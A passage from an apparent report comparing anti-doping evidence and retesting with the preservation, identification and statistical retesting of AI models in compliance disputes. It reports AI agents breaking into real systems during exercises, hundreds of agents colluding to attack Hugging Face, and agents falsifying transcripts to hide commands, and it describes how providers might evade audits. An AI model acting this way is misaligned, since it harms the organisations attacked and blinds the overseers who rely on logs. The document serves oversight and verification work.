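Sinkewitz had suggested that his ratios might be high because he had ridden about 200 kilometres the day before and gave his blood at 6.20 in the morning. The agency answered with a study that followed trained cyclists and triathletes over nine days of racing and found that their ratios all stayed far below the limits. Martial Saugy, whose Lausanne laboratory had tested Sinkewitz, co-wrote the study. In February 2014 the panel banned Sinkewitz for eight years, a length that reflected his earlier ban for testosterone.

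The panel distinguished Veerpalu's case as borderline, but it mixed up the limits for the two kits. It compared his ratio of 2.00 with a limit of 1.81 instead of 1.68, so he seemed about 10 per cent over the limit when he was 19 per cent over. Sinkewitz's lowest ratio was 39 per cent over the correct limit, so the distinction still holds, but it is weaker.

Relying on experts is reasonable when a result is far outside anything seen in thousands of other athletes, but it would be dangerous nearer the limit, where experts need to know how many clean athletes have the same reading, not just whether it looks abnormal to them. The panel's legal argument has also become harder to repeat. The Sports Integrity Initiative reports that the rules for this test have since moved into WADA technical documents, which laboratories must follow.

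Sinkewitz had also asked for a retest using a newer method, which measures two substances that increase in the blood after someone takes growth hormone. The panel held that he had no right to a different test. It added that the newer test was no more reliable and was not designed to detect a single dose taken within the previous twelve hours. A negative result might therefore have proved little, but the ruling leaves athletes without a right to the kind of retest most likely to reveal a flaw in the original method.

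### Reading a gel for EPO

The growth hormone test produces a numerical ratio, but the usual test for EPO, the hormone found in Varis's samples, produces an image that someone has to interpret.

Laboratory staff use antibodies to extract EPO from the urine, place it at one end of a slab of gel and apply an electric current, which pulls smaller molecules through the gel faster. Staff then transfer the proteins to a membrane and make the EPO visible as dark bands. Synthetic EPO usually carries slightly different sugars from the natural hormone, so its band tends to sit higher. Staff run samples of known natural and synthetic EPO alongside the athlete's for comparison.

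The comparison is hard when an athlete's sample shows a broad band that spreads from the natural region into the region where synthetic EPO appears. The band might contain both natural and synthetic hormone, or just a large amount of natural hormone that has smeared upwards. According to Sport Integrity Australia's *Statement on the Peter Bol matter*, a laboratory must get a second opinion from an expert in WADA's EPO working group before it reports a positive or atypical result.

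Peter Bol, an Australian Olympic runner, learned in January 2023 that his A sample had tested positive for synthetic EPO, and he received a mandatory provisional suspension. His B sample was atypical, which did not confirm the A result, and athletics officials lifted the suspension in mid-February. Sport Integrity Commission Te Kahu Raunui's *Peter Bol and the case of the atypical test* (2023) describes how Bol then claimed he had been exonerated, while the Australian anti-doping agency insisted that an atypical result was not a negative one.

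Bol's lawyers published a report by Chen (2023), a chemistry professor at the University of British Columbia. Chen argued that the laboratory had put too much of Bol's urine on the gel, which made the natural band spread. He added that Bol's natural band was strong, whereas someone who had recently taken synthetic EPO should have had a weak one, because the drug suppresses the body's own production. He also compared how dark the image was where synthetic EPO should appear. On one repeat run of the A sample, Bol's reading was 15 per cent of the maximum, against 20 per cent for urine known to contain no synthetic EPO.

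Chen judged both samples negative. In a letter to the agency, Bol's law firm, Global Sports Advocates (2023), cited four more scientists who thought the laboratories had mistaken natural EPO for synthetic. These were one side's experts, and no hearing tested their views against the laboratory's. But if Chen is right, the two samples looked much the same and the experts read them differently. The B test would then have helped Bol only because it gave people another chance to interpret similar images.

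The agency later closed the case. Nolan called the original result a false positive in *Peter Bol*, a report for *The West Australian*. Sport Integrity Australia's official account was only that the B sample did not confirm the A sample. The case therefore shows that qualified experts can disagree about an EPO image, but it does not show how often they wrongly accuse someone.

A second opinion can correct one reader's mistake, but it is less likely to help when the image itself is misleading, because both readers work from the same gel and criteria. Chen pointed out that the laboratory had not added a method, allowed by WADA's rules, that separates EPO by electric charge instead of size. That method could fail in its own ways, but it would be a more independent check than another gel of the same kind.

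An inherited variant of the EPO gene can also produce a natural form of the hormone that resembles the synthetic one on a gel. The B sample would show the same pattern, so an expert might read the bands correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion. A DNA test could identify an athlete who carries the variant, but carrying it would not rule out doping.

### Donald Berry's criticism

Berry (2008), a biostatistician at the MD Anderson Cancer Center, raised a more general objection in *The science of doping*, a commentary in *Nature*. He argued that anti-doping scientists had not established how often clean athletes tested positive, so nobody could say how much a positive result proved. He called the numerical evidence against Landis "non-informative", but did not claim that Landis was innocent.

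Bayes' theorem shows why that rate is so important. Let *d* be the share of samples that come from doped athletes, *t* the chance that the test catches a doped sample, and *f* the false-positive rate, which is the chance that a clean sample tests positive. The probability that a positive sample really came from a doped athlete is then

*dt* / (*dt* + (1 − *d*)*f*).

Suppose a laboratory tests 10,000 samples, 2 per cent of them from doped athletes, and catches half of those. It finds 100 doped athletes whatever the false-positive rate, but the number of clean athletes it accuses rises in proportion to that rate.

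| False-positive rate | Clean athletes accused | Share of positives that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 98 | 51 per cent |
| 0.1 per cent | About 10 | 91 per cent |
| 0.01 per cent | About 1 | 99 per cent |

Even with a test that clears 99 per cent of clean athletes, nearly half of the positive results here would be false. Repeated testing increases the risk to each athlete. With a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, a clean cyclist tested eight times in one race would have almost an 8 per cent chance of at least one positive result.

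*Nature* printed three letters in response that September. One, by Sottas, Saudan and colleagues (2008), was titled "Doping: a paradigm shift has taken place in testing". Pierre-Edouard Sottas had worked on the statistics behind the Athlete Biological Passport, which compares athletes with their own earlier readings. This comparison helps with people whose natural levels are unusual but stable, but it does not supply a false-positive rate for a single test such as the one Landis failed.

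The following year Bowers, the chief science officer of the American anti-doping agency, defended the system more broadly in *The International Antidoping System and Why It Works*. He complained that Landis's defence team had publicly attacked the laboratory and its staff before both hearings.

Another good reply to Berry, which does not depend on trusting the laboratories, is that his objection is weaker for drugs the body never makes, such as roxadustat. If a mass spectrometer correctly identifies roxadustat, the athlete's body cannot have produced it, and the remaining risks are mainly contamination and laboratory error.

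The number of positive tests also limits how high the false-positive rate can be. In Veerpalu's case, the federation reported 12 positives from more than 10,000 growth hormone tests. Even if all 12 athletes had been clean, the rate would have been about 0.12 per cent, so the 1 per cent row in the table is far too pessimistic for that test.

But a low false-positive rate does not show that most of the 12 were guilty. The federation considered at least eight of the results genuine, because four athletes had admitted using the hormone, one had medical permission and three had not contested the finding. Veerpalu replied that some athletes confess to get a shorter ban and others cannot afford to contest a finding. If the other four results were all false, the rate would be about 0.04 per cent, four times WADA's target, and a third of the 12 athletes would have been wrongly accused.

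Berry's criticism also figured in Veerpalu's appeal. He and the Estonian statistician Krista Fischer both took part, according to the magazine Outside. WADA has since answered much of the objection for growth hormone by basing its limits on thousands of measurements and a published analysis. Laboratories now use separate limits for men and women and also have the newer blood test that Sinkewitz requested.

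Researchers could measure how often experts misread EPO gels by giving them unlabelled gels from doped and undoped volunteers and counting the mistakes. More data on natural hormone levels would not show this error rate. The undoped group should include people with very strong natural bands and carriers of the gene variant, because their samples are the most likely to be mistaken for doped ones.

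## What would have to be preserved of an AI model

Even a reliable test proves nothing against a developer if the tester runs it on the wrong system. A doping laboratory avoids this mistake with a sealed, numbered bottle that contains the whole specimen. The nearest equivalent for AI is a preserved copy of the model's weights, along with the software, settings and instructions needed to run the accused system again.

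### More than the weights

The weights make up most of the copy, but a model with the same weights can obey a rule in one setting and break it in another. Anthropic assessed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. They also ran without the filters that block cyberattacks in released products. Anthropic found that the filters on one such product, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth.

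A tester might therefore never see a break-in when running the finished product, or might wrongly conclude from running the bare weights that any customer could cause one.

| Part of the system | How it can change the result |
|---|---|
| Standing instructions | An order to attack only the named target could prevent a break-in elsewhere |
| Tools and network access | Without the open connection, the Claude models could not have reached outside organisations |
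| Safety filters | A filter can block an attack that the model has started |
| Sampling settings | A higher "temperature" makes unlikely answers more common |
| Software version | An update that shortens long conversations differently could drop a safety instruction |
| Hardware | Chips round numbers differently, which can tip a near tie between two words and redirect a long task |

Temperature controls how strongly the software favours the most likely next word. At temperature *T*, the odds between two words are their odds at temperature 1 raised to the power 1/*T*. Suppose a model is choosing between a word that begins a refusal and one that begins a dangerous answer, with odds of 99 to 1 in favour of refusing at temperature 1. At temperature 2 the odds fall to about 10 to 1, so the chance of a dangerous answer rises from 1 per cent to about 9 per cent. If an agreement allowed one such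 answer in fifty, the model would pass at temperature 1 and fail at temperature 2.

Developers also compress models to run them more cheaply, by storing each weight less precisely. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, ran a small Llama model on general-knowledge questions. It answered 51.4 per cent correctly with 4-bit weights and 58.9 per cent with 16-bit weights. The two set-ups also differed in how much text the model could take in at once, so compression may not explain the whole gap. Even so, a developer that deployed the compressed version and preserved only the original would have preserved a noticeably different system from the one it deployed.

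An AI agent works through a long series of actions, so the preserved copy must also include the task and a record of the earlier steps. Anthropic reran Claude Opus 4.7 from points partway through its incident, adding clues that nobody had authorised the attack, and the model then went ahead with it significantly less often.

### A specimen that never runs out

Every test uses up some urine, and too little of Kaisa Varis's was left for a third test. Testers can copy a model exactly, so they can run it thousands of times and give each side its own copy. The copies do not decay as long as someone checks the storage, so an accuser could not argue, as WADA's rules sometimes allow, that a retest was negative because the specimen had degraded.

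Copies are also small. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on an ordinary hard drive. Copies are therefore inexpensive to keep, but also easy to steal. A stolen urine sample is of little use to a thief, but someone who steals a model with a forbidden capability gets what the agreement was meant to keep out of circulation. Any extra copies made to protect the accused would therefore have to be guarded too.

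Substitution is also harder to prevent than in sport. An official watches the athlete provide the urine sample, but nobody can recognise a model by looking at the trillion numbers that make it up. A developer could hand over an earlier version, or one it had retrained to refuse the disputed task. An accuser with access to the copy could retrain it to misbehave. The method of establishing the model's identity therefore has to protect both the developer and the accuser.

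Preservation also has to start before anyone makes an accusation. One of Anthropic's four incidents happened in January 2026, but the company didn't find it until August. That incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, and another involved an internal research model. A rule that covered only publicly released models would have missed both. An agreement would also have to set how long developers must keep their copies.

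### Hashes and escrow

The simplest way to identify a copy is to record its hashes in advance.

1. Before using a system, the developer computes a hash of every file in the copy, including the instructions and settings as well as the weights.
2. The developer signs and dates the list of hashes and enters it in a public log that nobody can rewrite.
3. If a dispute arises, the tester computes the hashes of the preserved copy and compares them with the list.

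Changing a single weight produces a different hash, and with a modern hash function nobody knows how to construct a second file with the same hash as the first. The developer can publish the hash safely because nobody can work out the weights from it. The hash serves as both the seal and the code number on a sample bottle.

The copy needs to be in escrow, meaning that someone other than the developer keeps it, because a list of hashes does not stop anyone from deleting the file. To reduce the risk of theft, the developer could encrypt the copy and divide the key among three holders so that any two can open it. One dishonest holder could then neither steal the model nor block a retest. (Choosing holders whom both sides trust is a separate problem.) When the developer deposits the copy, somebody must also check that it decrypts into a working system with the listed hashes. Otherwise the developer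 could deposit random numbers and nobody would find out until a dispute.

Hashes and escrow prove that a file has not changed since the developer registered it, but not that the developer's customers were using that file, so a developer could register a harmless model and run a dangerous one.

### Attestation from secure hardware

Some processors can run software in a protected area that even the machine's owner cannot normally read or alter. The processor computes a hash of the software it loads there and signs the hash with a key that outsiders are not supposed to be able to extract. This signed statement is called an attestation. Schnabl and colleagues, at the University of Cambridge, designed a three-stage audit that uses attestations.

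1. **Preparation.** If the model is too big for the protected area used in the audit, the developer can compress it inside another one. The hardware signs a statement linking the hash of the compressed version to that of the original.
2. **Audit.** The developer loads the encrypted model, and the auditor loads the encrypted test. Neither sees the other's material. The hardware signs a statement linking the hashes of the model and the test to the score, which goes into a public log.
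3. **Use.** When a customer later sends a prompt, the software in the protected area first checks that it has loaded the audited model. The customer receives the answer with a signed statement linking it to the model and the prompt.

The third stage would help most in a breach case. If a service worked this way, an accuser who received an incriminating answer could prove which model produced it. Schnabl and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, whose operator could prove in court after an accident that the car had been running a properly audited model.

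Schnabl and colleagues' prototype ran the small Llama model on Amazon's secure hardware, with 500 prompts from each of three standard tests. It worked, but it processed fewer than two tokens (words or parts of words) a second, against 202 on a graphics chip. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the 12 cents on a graphics chip. Most of the extra cost came from using ordinary processors, while the protection itself roughly doubled the price. The team expected secure graphics chips to cut the overhead to as little as five times, but in 2025 such chips could not protect a model spread across several of them, as the largest models are.

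Everyone involved also has to trust the company that makes the hardware. The parties could repeat the audit on hardware from several companies, and each could rely on the result from the company it trusted. But a flaw in any one of those systems would then expose the model.

*Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) addresses another weakness of hashes. If the weights are secret, an outsider learns only that a file with a certain hash is running, and must trust the developer about what that file does. The paper proposes property-based attestation, in which an audit program that anyone can inspect runs on protected hardware. The hardware signs a certificate linking the file's hash to a property, such as the model's score on a safety test. Separately, an open-source server reports the hash of the weights it has loaded. If the two hashes match, the outsider knows that the running model is the one that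 got the score, without seeing the weights.

Imamura only sketches this use for model weights, and the prototype checked short programs for security flaws. Imamura also acknowledges three limits that would matter in a dispute.

- **Selective disclosure.** A developer could run many audits and show only the favourable certificates. The agreement would have to specify which tests count.
- **Outside software.** A program may depend on other software that somebody can change without changing the audited file. This is another reason to record hashes for the whole system.
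- **Physical attacks.** Researchers have extracted signing keys from current hardware with equipment costing under $1,000. Anyone with such a key can forge attestations.

A physical attack requires access to the machine, so Imamura recommends a neutral host, such as a cloud company. That would be hard to arrange for a developer that runs its models in its own data centres, and harder still if the accused were a state, which could probably order a cloud company on its territory to give it access to the machine.

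### Comparing a service with a reference copy

Without attestation, an investigator can still check whether a service behaves like the preserved copy. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes one method. The investigator sends the same prompts to the service and to a reference model, then ranks each of the service's answers among many from the reference. If the two models are the same, the ranks should be spread evenly. If the ranks bunch together, something differs, which could be the compression, later training, a hidden instruction or the whole model.

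A dishonest provider might use a different model for only some requests, or recognise the investigator's prompts and send those to the right model. The test prompts therefore need to look like ordinary traffic.

A crude test would wrongly flag all honest providers, because they run the same model with different settings and hardware. *API-TAIL* (2026) reports a method that adjusts for differences in the temperature setting and counts the answers that still look unusual. It allows for other legitimate differences by comparing that count with the counts from a range of honest set-ups. The method kept false alarms within its target on all 26 honest services tested. With a few hundred requests that cost only cents, it could also detect a provider that sent 10 per cent of requests to another model.

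This method would make it risky for a developer to hand over a tamer model than the one its customers use. It would be much less effective against a developer that rarely diverted requests to another model. If the developer diverted one request in 10,000, an investigator who sent 300 would have only a 3 per cent chance of receiving any answer from the other model. A developer that diverted only requests for help with cyberattacks could also escape notice unless the investigator made such requests.

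The comparison also covers only the service as it was on the day of the test. If the developer has replaced its model since the alleged breach, the investigator would need answers from the old model that someone saved at the time.

### Openly released weights

Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, which solves several of these problems. Anyone can compute the hash, the accused cannot destroy the evidence, and theft is no longer a concern. An outside laboratory can repeat the test without asking permission.

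Publishing a model's weights makes it much harder to say whose system broke the rule. People who download the model can train it further, remove its safeguards and connect it to their tools. If one of these altered versions breaks into a hospital's network, its hash will not match the released file's. Even an innocent user who compresses the weights creates a file with a new hash. The published weights can help show what the developer released, but the evidence of what the attacker ran is on the attacker's computers.

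An agreement would have to specify whether a developer is responsible only for what the released file can do as published, or also for what others can easily make it do. If the developer is responsible for both, testing the preserved copy as published is not enough, and the rules have to specify how much further training a tester may do.

### Retesting a model and proving an event

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had given them exercises in attacking software, many of which turned out to be impossible. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

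METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what the agents did. Two employees of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They could not retest the unreleased model that accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI said that its own researchers could not use it either.

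Their evidence consisted of about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files. These showed that one agent found working Hugging Face passwords exposed on the internet on 10 July and shared them. Early the next day, the same agent discovered how to make Hugging Face's server release unrelated data. That afternoon, another agent became able to run its own commands there.

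No rerun could have established that sequence, because it depended on passwords that happened to be exposed and on messages from hundreds of other agents, which even a perfect copy of the model would not reproduce. If METR had been able to run the model again, it could have estimated the tendency of such agents to join an attack.

Anthropic's reruns of the internal research model show that it can be misleading to confuse what a model tends to do with what it did. During one of its incidents, the model realised that its target was real and stopped attacking, but when Anthropic reran it from points in the transcript, it usually continued. A tribunal that had only the reruns would probably have wrongly decided that the model had continued the attack during the incident, though it might have thought the model safer than it was if it had seen only the transcript.

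An agreement that forbids particular acts therefore has to preserve logs as well as models, and the Hugging Face case shows that the logs an investigator receives can be incomplete. METR relied on OpenAI to select the transcripts. METR looked for the agents that had written 15 messages about the attack, but found only three of those agents in the roughly 285 transcripts OpenAI had supplied by then. A later set of transcripts covered most of the activity.

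The agents had also learned to make a transcript show one command while the machine ran another. METR found this in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7 per cent. All the cases it saw were small experiments, but it could not rule out better-hidden ones. OpenAI copied the messages on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that stored them. METR thought it unlikely that the agents had altered the messages in any important way, but could not rule it out.

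Software that the agents cannot reach would produce better logs. It would sign a record of every command and include in each record the hash of the one before, so that a later deletion or change would break the chain of hashes. Sending the latest hash to an outside body every few minutes would stop the developer from rewriting the whole chain without being detected.

### Sun Yang and the smashed container

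So far the accused has at least kept the evidence. The Chinese swimmer Sun Yang did not let testers take his sample away from his home in Hangzhou on the night of 4 September 2018, according to the Court of Arbitration for Sport's *World Anti-Doping Agency v. Sun Yang & Fédération Internationale de Natation*.

Three people came to collect blood and urine for the international swimming federation. Sun signed the form and gave blood. He then noticed a male assistant on the team photographing him. The assistant left the test, and no urine was collected because nobody else on the team could watch Sun provide it. Sun and his doctor decided that the team's papers were inadequate and that the blood could not leave. A security guard broke open one of the sealed containers with a hammer while Sun held a light, and Sun tore up the form.

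The swimming federation's panel cleared Sun in January 2019 because two of the three collectors had not shown proper authorisation. WADA appealed, and the CAS panel found that the collectors' papers met the rules and that Sun had tampered with the doping control process. It said he should have recorded his objections and let the collectors leave with the blood. Because he had served a three-month ban in 2014, the rules doubled the standard four-year ban to eight years.

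In December 2020 the Swiss Federal Tribunal annulled that award because the panel's president, Franco Frattini, had posted tweets about the treatment of dogs in China that cast doubt on his impartiality. A new CAS panel reheard the case and, in June 2021, banned Sun for four years and three months. The new ban was shorter mainly because the 2021 Code had ended automatic doubling for a second violation.

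The blood survived because the guard broke only the outer container and Sun's doctor kept the tube that was inside it. But the first panel held that nobody could validly test the blood once it had left the testers' custody. A model copy could more easily remain usable as evidence after leaving custody. If an official had recorded its hash beforehand, the developer could keep the copy for a year, and a matching hash on its return would show that nothing had changed.

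### What to infer from deleted weights

Neither Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) panel had to decide what was in Sun's blood, because tampering is a violation in its own right. An AI agreement could likewise make it a violation to destroy a preserved copy, and punish this at least as heavily as the breach the copy might have revealed. Otherwise a guilty developer would do better to delete the weights and accept the smaller penalty. The agreement could also require developers who dispute an inspector's authority to hand over the copy under protest, as CAS said Sun should have done.

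Sometimes a tribunal will still have to decide whether the original accusation was true, for instance when another country wants to know whether a dangerous model exists. Article 3.2.5 of the 2021 Code lets a doping panel draw an adverse inference when an athlete refuses to attend the hearing and answer questions. A tribunal could similarly draw an adverse inference when a developer has deleted a model's weights, but the inference is weaker the more often innocent developers delete theirs.

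Deletion of a model is much stronger evidence of guilt if the developer had a clear duty to preserve it and had been warned. Invented figures can illustrate this. Suppose the tribunal initially considers guilt and innocence equally likely. Without a duty to keep old models, perhaps 40 per cent of guilty developers and 20 per cent of innocent ones would already have deleted the model, so a deletion would raise the probability of guilt from 50 to only 67 per cent. If the agreement required preservation and the tribunal had sent a warning, perhaps 20 per cent of guilty developers would still delete the weights, but only 1 per cent of innocent ones would. A deletion would then raise the probability of guilt to about 95 per cent.

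A developer that hasn't crossed a red line might have other motives for destroying a model, such as hiding stolen training data or keeping a dangerous model away from thieves. Fear of theft is a weaker excuse than it looks, because the developer can instead encrypt the model and take it out of use, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face attack.

The consequences should also depend on who lost the copy. When the Athens laboratory ruined Tyler Hamilton's blood sample by freezing it, the mistake protected him. By the same logic, a developer should benefit if an inspector or escrow holder loses the copy of its model. If the developer loses the copy through carelessness, a reasonable rule would bar it from using a retest to challenge the first finding but let it dispute that finding on other grounds.

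Any inference should also be limited to what the missing evidence could have shown. The deletion of a model's weights can support a finding that the model had a forbidden capability or tendency, but it is much weaker evidence that the model broke into a particular hospital. Deleted logs would be far more suspicious for that allegation.

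## When a second test of an AI model confirms the first

A preserved copy lets testers run the accused model again, but two properly conducted runs of the same model often differ. A tribunal has to know how much difference is normal before it can say whether a retest has confirmed a finding.

### Why one model gives different answers

Part of the variation is deliberate, since most AI software picks each word partly at random. In *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026), an AI agent using the weaker of two models attempted the same fault-diagnosis tasks three times and got 62, 69 and 76 per cent of them right. With the stronger model, far fewer tasks came out right on some attempts and wrong on others.

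A tester can remove this randomness by setting the temperature to zero, so that the software always takes the most likely word. The answers still vary because of rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it starts with 1.00, rounding removes each small number and the total is 1.00. If it adds the small numbers first, the total is 1.008, which rounds to 1.01.

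Graphics chips split long sums into parts and combine them in an order that depends on the type of chip, how many chips share the work and how many requests they handle together (the batch size). The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which word a model chooses when two are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows a model choosing "know" with a probability of 49.75 per cent, against 43.91 per cent for "have". On another set-up, "have" led by 46.65 per cent to 46.64, and the two answers differed from that word on.

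Researchers ran four fairly small models on 12 combinations of chip type, chip count and batch size. At the usual 16-bit precision, more than 90 per cent of one model's answers to 500 maths problems diverged at some point between combinations, but the standard deviation of its score was only about one percentage point. On a contest with 30 problems, the standard deviation was nine points. Different wording is therefore weak evidence that two tests disagree about a model, and short tests can disagree a good deal by chance.

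Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, compared three types of chip. At least two of the chips produced different text for between 31 and 100 per cent of problems, depending on the model and the test. They also found that one model's template inserted the current date into its instructions, so tests that ran past midnight used different prompts. This alone changed the text for up to 37.6 per cent of problems.

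If the model is an agent with tools, a second test can differ from the first for more reasons. A web page may have changed since the first test, or a company may have replaced the leaked password that made a break-in possible. Testers can record or simulate the original environment, but the model may then notice that it is fake.

### What repeatable answers cost

Engineers can make a model's answers almost perfectly repeatable by calculating at higher precision, but this takes more memory and time. When Yuan and colleagues did every calculation at 32-bit precision, the share of maths answers that diverged fell to 2.2 per cent, and memory use and running time doubled.

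Another approach fixes the order of every sum, whatever the batch size. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found that this made a widely used system 24 to 36 per cent slower. If even one request in a batch of 11 needed a repeatable answer, the whole batch had to use the slow method, and output fell by 56 per cent. Their system answers everything at full speed, then rechecks only the requests that must be repeatable and redoes any part that does not match. In the same 11-request example, it came within 3 per cent of full speed.

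That works on one type of chip. Cooper and colleagues made three types of chip do the main sums in the same order. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and test, every answer then matched, and in the twelfth the answers differed on one problem. All the models they tested fitted on one chip, but the largest models need more than one.

These costs would be easily manageable for a retest of a few thousand runs. They would be a greater burden for a company serving millions of customers, and a breach is likely to happen during that ordinary service. If the system was not running in a repeatable mode at the time, nobody can guarantee that its exact output can be reproduced later.

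### One success or a rate

For most banned drugs, the B sample only has to show that the substance is present, but for natural hormones it has to show a level above a limit. A forbidden capability in an AI model is like most banned drugs in this respect, and a forbidden tendency is like a natural hormone.

One well-documented success can prove a capability. Kaur (2026) expresses this as a ratio in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. If a test would wrongly credit an incapable model with success one time in 100, a reproduced success multiplies the odds that the model is capable by 100. Failing to produce a rare behaviour barely changes the odds, because most runs would not show it even if the model were capable of it.

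A success is well documented if the record shows that nobody gave the model hints, that the target had the defences the agreement describes, and that luck is an unlikely explanation. A program that guesses a four-digit code at random has about a 63 per cent chance of finding it within 10,000 guesses, and that success would not count as a capability. The agreement therefore has to set a limit on the number of attempts.

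The most useful way to retest a capability is to check the recorded success for flaws. The finding should be withdrawn if, for example, a supposedly well-defended network turns out to have had a factory-set password, but not merely because the model fails when the testers try again.

Developers often measure capability by counting a task as solved if any of several attempts works. According to *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), one Anthropic evaluation allowed 30 attempts per task, and a Google report on Gemini allowed between 5 and 30. With 30 attempts, a model that succeeds on 1 per cent of attempts has a 26 per cent chance of solving the task, and one that succeeds on 5 per cent has a 79 per cent chance. This is a reasonable way to look for a capability, but it doesn't measure how often the model succeeds. According to the paper,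 a reported rate of 0 per cent also means little unless the developer gives the number of trials.

When the accusation is that a model has a certain tendency, the choice of test conditions matters as much as the number of runs. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) distinguishes testing to discover faults, which looks for the conditions most likely to make a system fail, from testing to assess reliability, which has to resemble the intended use. An accuser who searches for the most provocative prompts and gets a failure rate of 20 per cent has not shown that the rate in ordinary use exceeds 1 per cent.

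In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model's best performance can differ from its most consistent performance. They gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy. The top five models got 96 to 98 per cent right on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8 per cent when they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and close variants of a question. These five models solved every group of questions when they were allowed several chances.

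The team built the exam from questions that some model had already got wrong, so these figures do not describe everyday use. But they show why a retest of a capability should not require the model to succeed at the prohibited task every time. A model that succeeds in 97 per cent of runs has only about a 54 per cent chance of succeeding in 20 runs in a row.

### What a clean retest proves

A model that misbehaves in 1 per cent of attempts, as in the earlier example, has about a 37 per cent chance (0.99^100) of passing 100 independent trials without a failure. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure, testers need at least 299 trials, the smallest *n* for which 0.99^*n* is no more than 0.05.

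The number of trials needed is roughly three divided by the rate of misbehavior, so a model that misbehaves once in 1,000 attempts needs about 3,000 trials. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) traces this kind of bound to work published in 1934 and 1983. James Hanley, who later led the growth hormone study, co-wrote the 1983 paper.

The same formula gives the failure rates that a clean result rules out. After 100 clean trials, the testers can exclude, with 95 per cent confidence, only rates above about 3 per cent. After 299, they can exclude rates above 1 per cent. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) uses a rule of this kind to certify that a system is at least 99 per cent reliable. The rule requires 299 trials if none fail, or 473 if one does.

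A clean retest does not clear a model the way a negative B sample clears an athlete. A drug in the urine should be in every portion the laboratory takes, but a behaviour that occurs in 1 per cent of runs is absent from the other 99 per cent.

Clean results still provide some evidence, and Kaur calculates how much. Suppose a tribunal is deciding whether a model fails in 1 per cent of runs or 0.5 per cent. If the model completes 520 runs without failing, the odds shift towards the lower rate by a factor of nearly 14. If the rates are 0.1 and 0.05 per cent instead, the same result shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.3.

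### When a failure rate is over the limit

A raw percentage is a poor basis for finding that a model exceeded a limit. Schnabl and colleagues ran the same compressed model through a 500-prompt test on three set-ups, and it gave toxic answers to 2.4, 2.0 and 1.7 per cent of the prompts. They attributed the differences to random sampling. If the limit had been 2 per cent, the model would have been over it on one set-up, exactly at it on another and under it on the third.

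A better rule is that the lower end of the estimate, called the one-sided 95 per cent lower bound, must exceed the limit. A model that failed at exactly this rate would have a 5 per cent chance of producing at least as many failures as the testers saw. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) applies the standard exact version, the Clopper-Pearson bound, to harmful outputs.

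Suppose the limit is 1 per cent and the model fails 9 times in 300 trials. The observed rate is 3 per cent and the lower bound is about 1.6 per cent, which is above the limit, so the retest confirms the breach. A retest supports the developer if the upper bound, calculated in the same way, is below the limit.

| Failures in 300 trials | Lower bound | Upper bound | Result with a 1 per cent limit |
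|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 per cent | Just under 1 per cent | Below the limit |
| 3 | 0.3 per cent | 2.6 per cent | Undecided |
| 6 | 0.9 per cent | 3.9 per cent | Undecided |
| 7 | 1.1 per cent | 4.3 per cent | Above the limit |
| 9 | 1.6 per cent | 5.2 per cent | Above the limit |

One to six failures leave the question open, and the agreement would have to specify what happens then. It could require more trials, provided it fixed their number and the method of analysis before the first run. Otherwise the accusation should count as unproven.

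The rule protects models near the limit but misses some that exceed it. With 300 trials, it would wrongly confirm a breach about 3 per cent of the time for a model whose true rate was exactly 1 per cent. It would correctly confirm a breach only 39 per cent of the time for a model with a true rate of 2 per cent, and about 80 per cent of the time for one with a rate of 3 per cent. With 3,000 trials, the figure for the 2 per cent model would rise to more than 99 per cent. Running more trials would therefore reduce the number of missed breaches, and it is much easier to run more trials on a model than to run more tests on a single urine sample.

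A tribunal might also think a 3 per cent risk of a wrong finding is too high. WADA aimed for a risk of one in 10,000 with growth hormone. To match that for a model exactly at the limit, the rule would have to require 12 failures in 300 instead of seven. The parties would at least not have to estimate the limit from a small sample, as WADA did before Veerpalu's case, because they would agree on it.

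The testers have to fix the number of runs beforehand, because an accuser who keeps testing can eventually get a high failure count by chance. If a model's true failure rate is exactly 1 per cent, an accuser might test it in batches of 300 and report the first batch with seven or more failures. The chance of finding such a batch within 20 batches is almost even.

The retest also has to prove the breach without the first test's results. Accusers bring cases because a first result was high, and some first results are high by luck, so combining the two tests can overstate the failure rate. Suppose the first test found 9 failures in 300 and the retest finds 4 in 300. The combined 13 in 600 would have a lower bound of about 1.3 per cent and would seem to prove the breach, although the retest alone falls well short.

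Finally, the runs have to be independent, or nearly so. Three hundred runs might consist of 30 tasks repeated ten times each. If a model that fails a task once tends to fail it again, the repeats add little information. With a correlation of 0.5 between runs of the same task, the 300 runs carry about as much information as 55 independent ones. Nine failures on a single task would show that the model tends to fail that task, but would be weak evidence about the other tasks.

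### Exact replay and fresh trials

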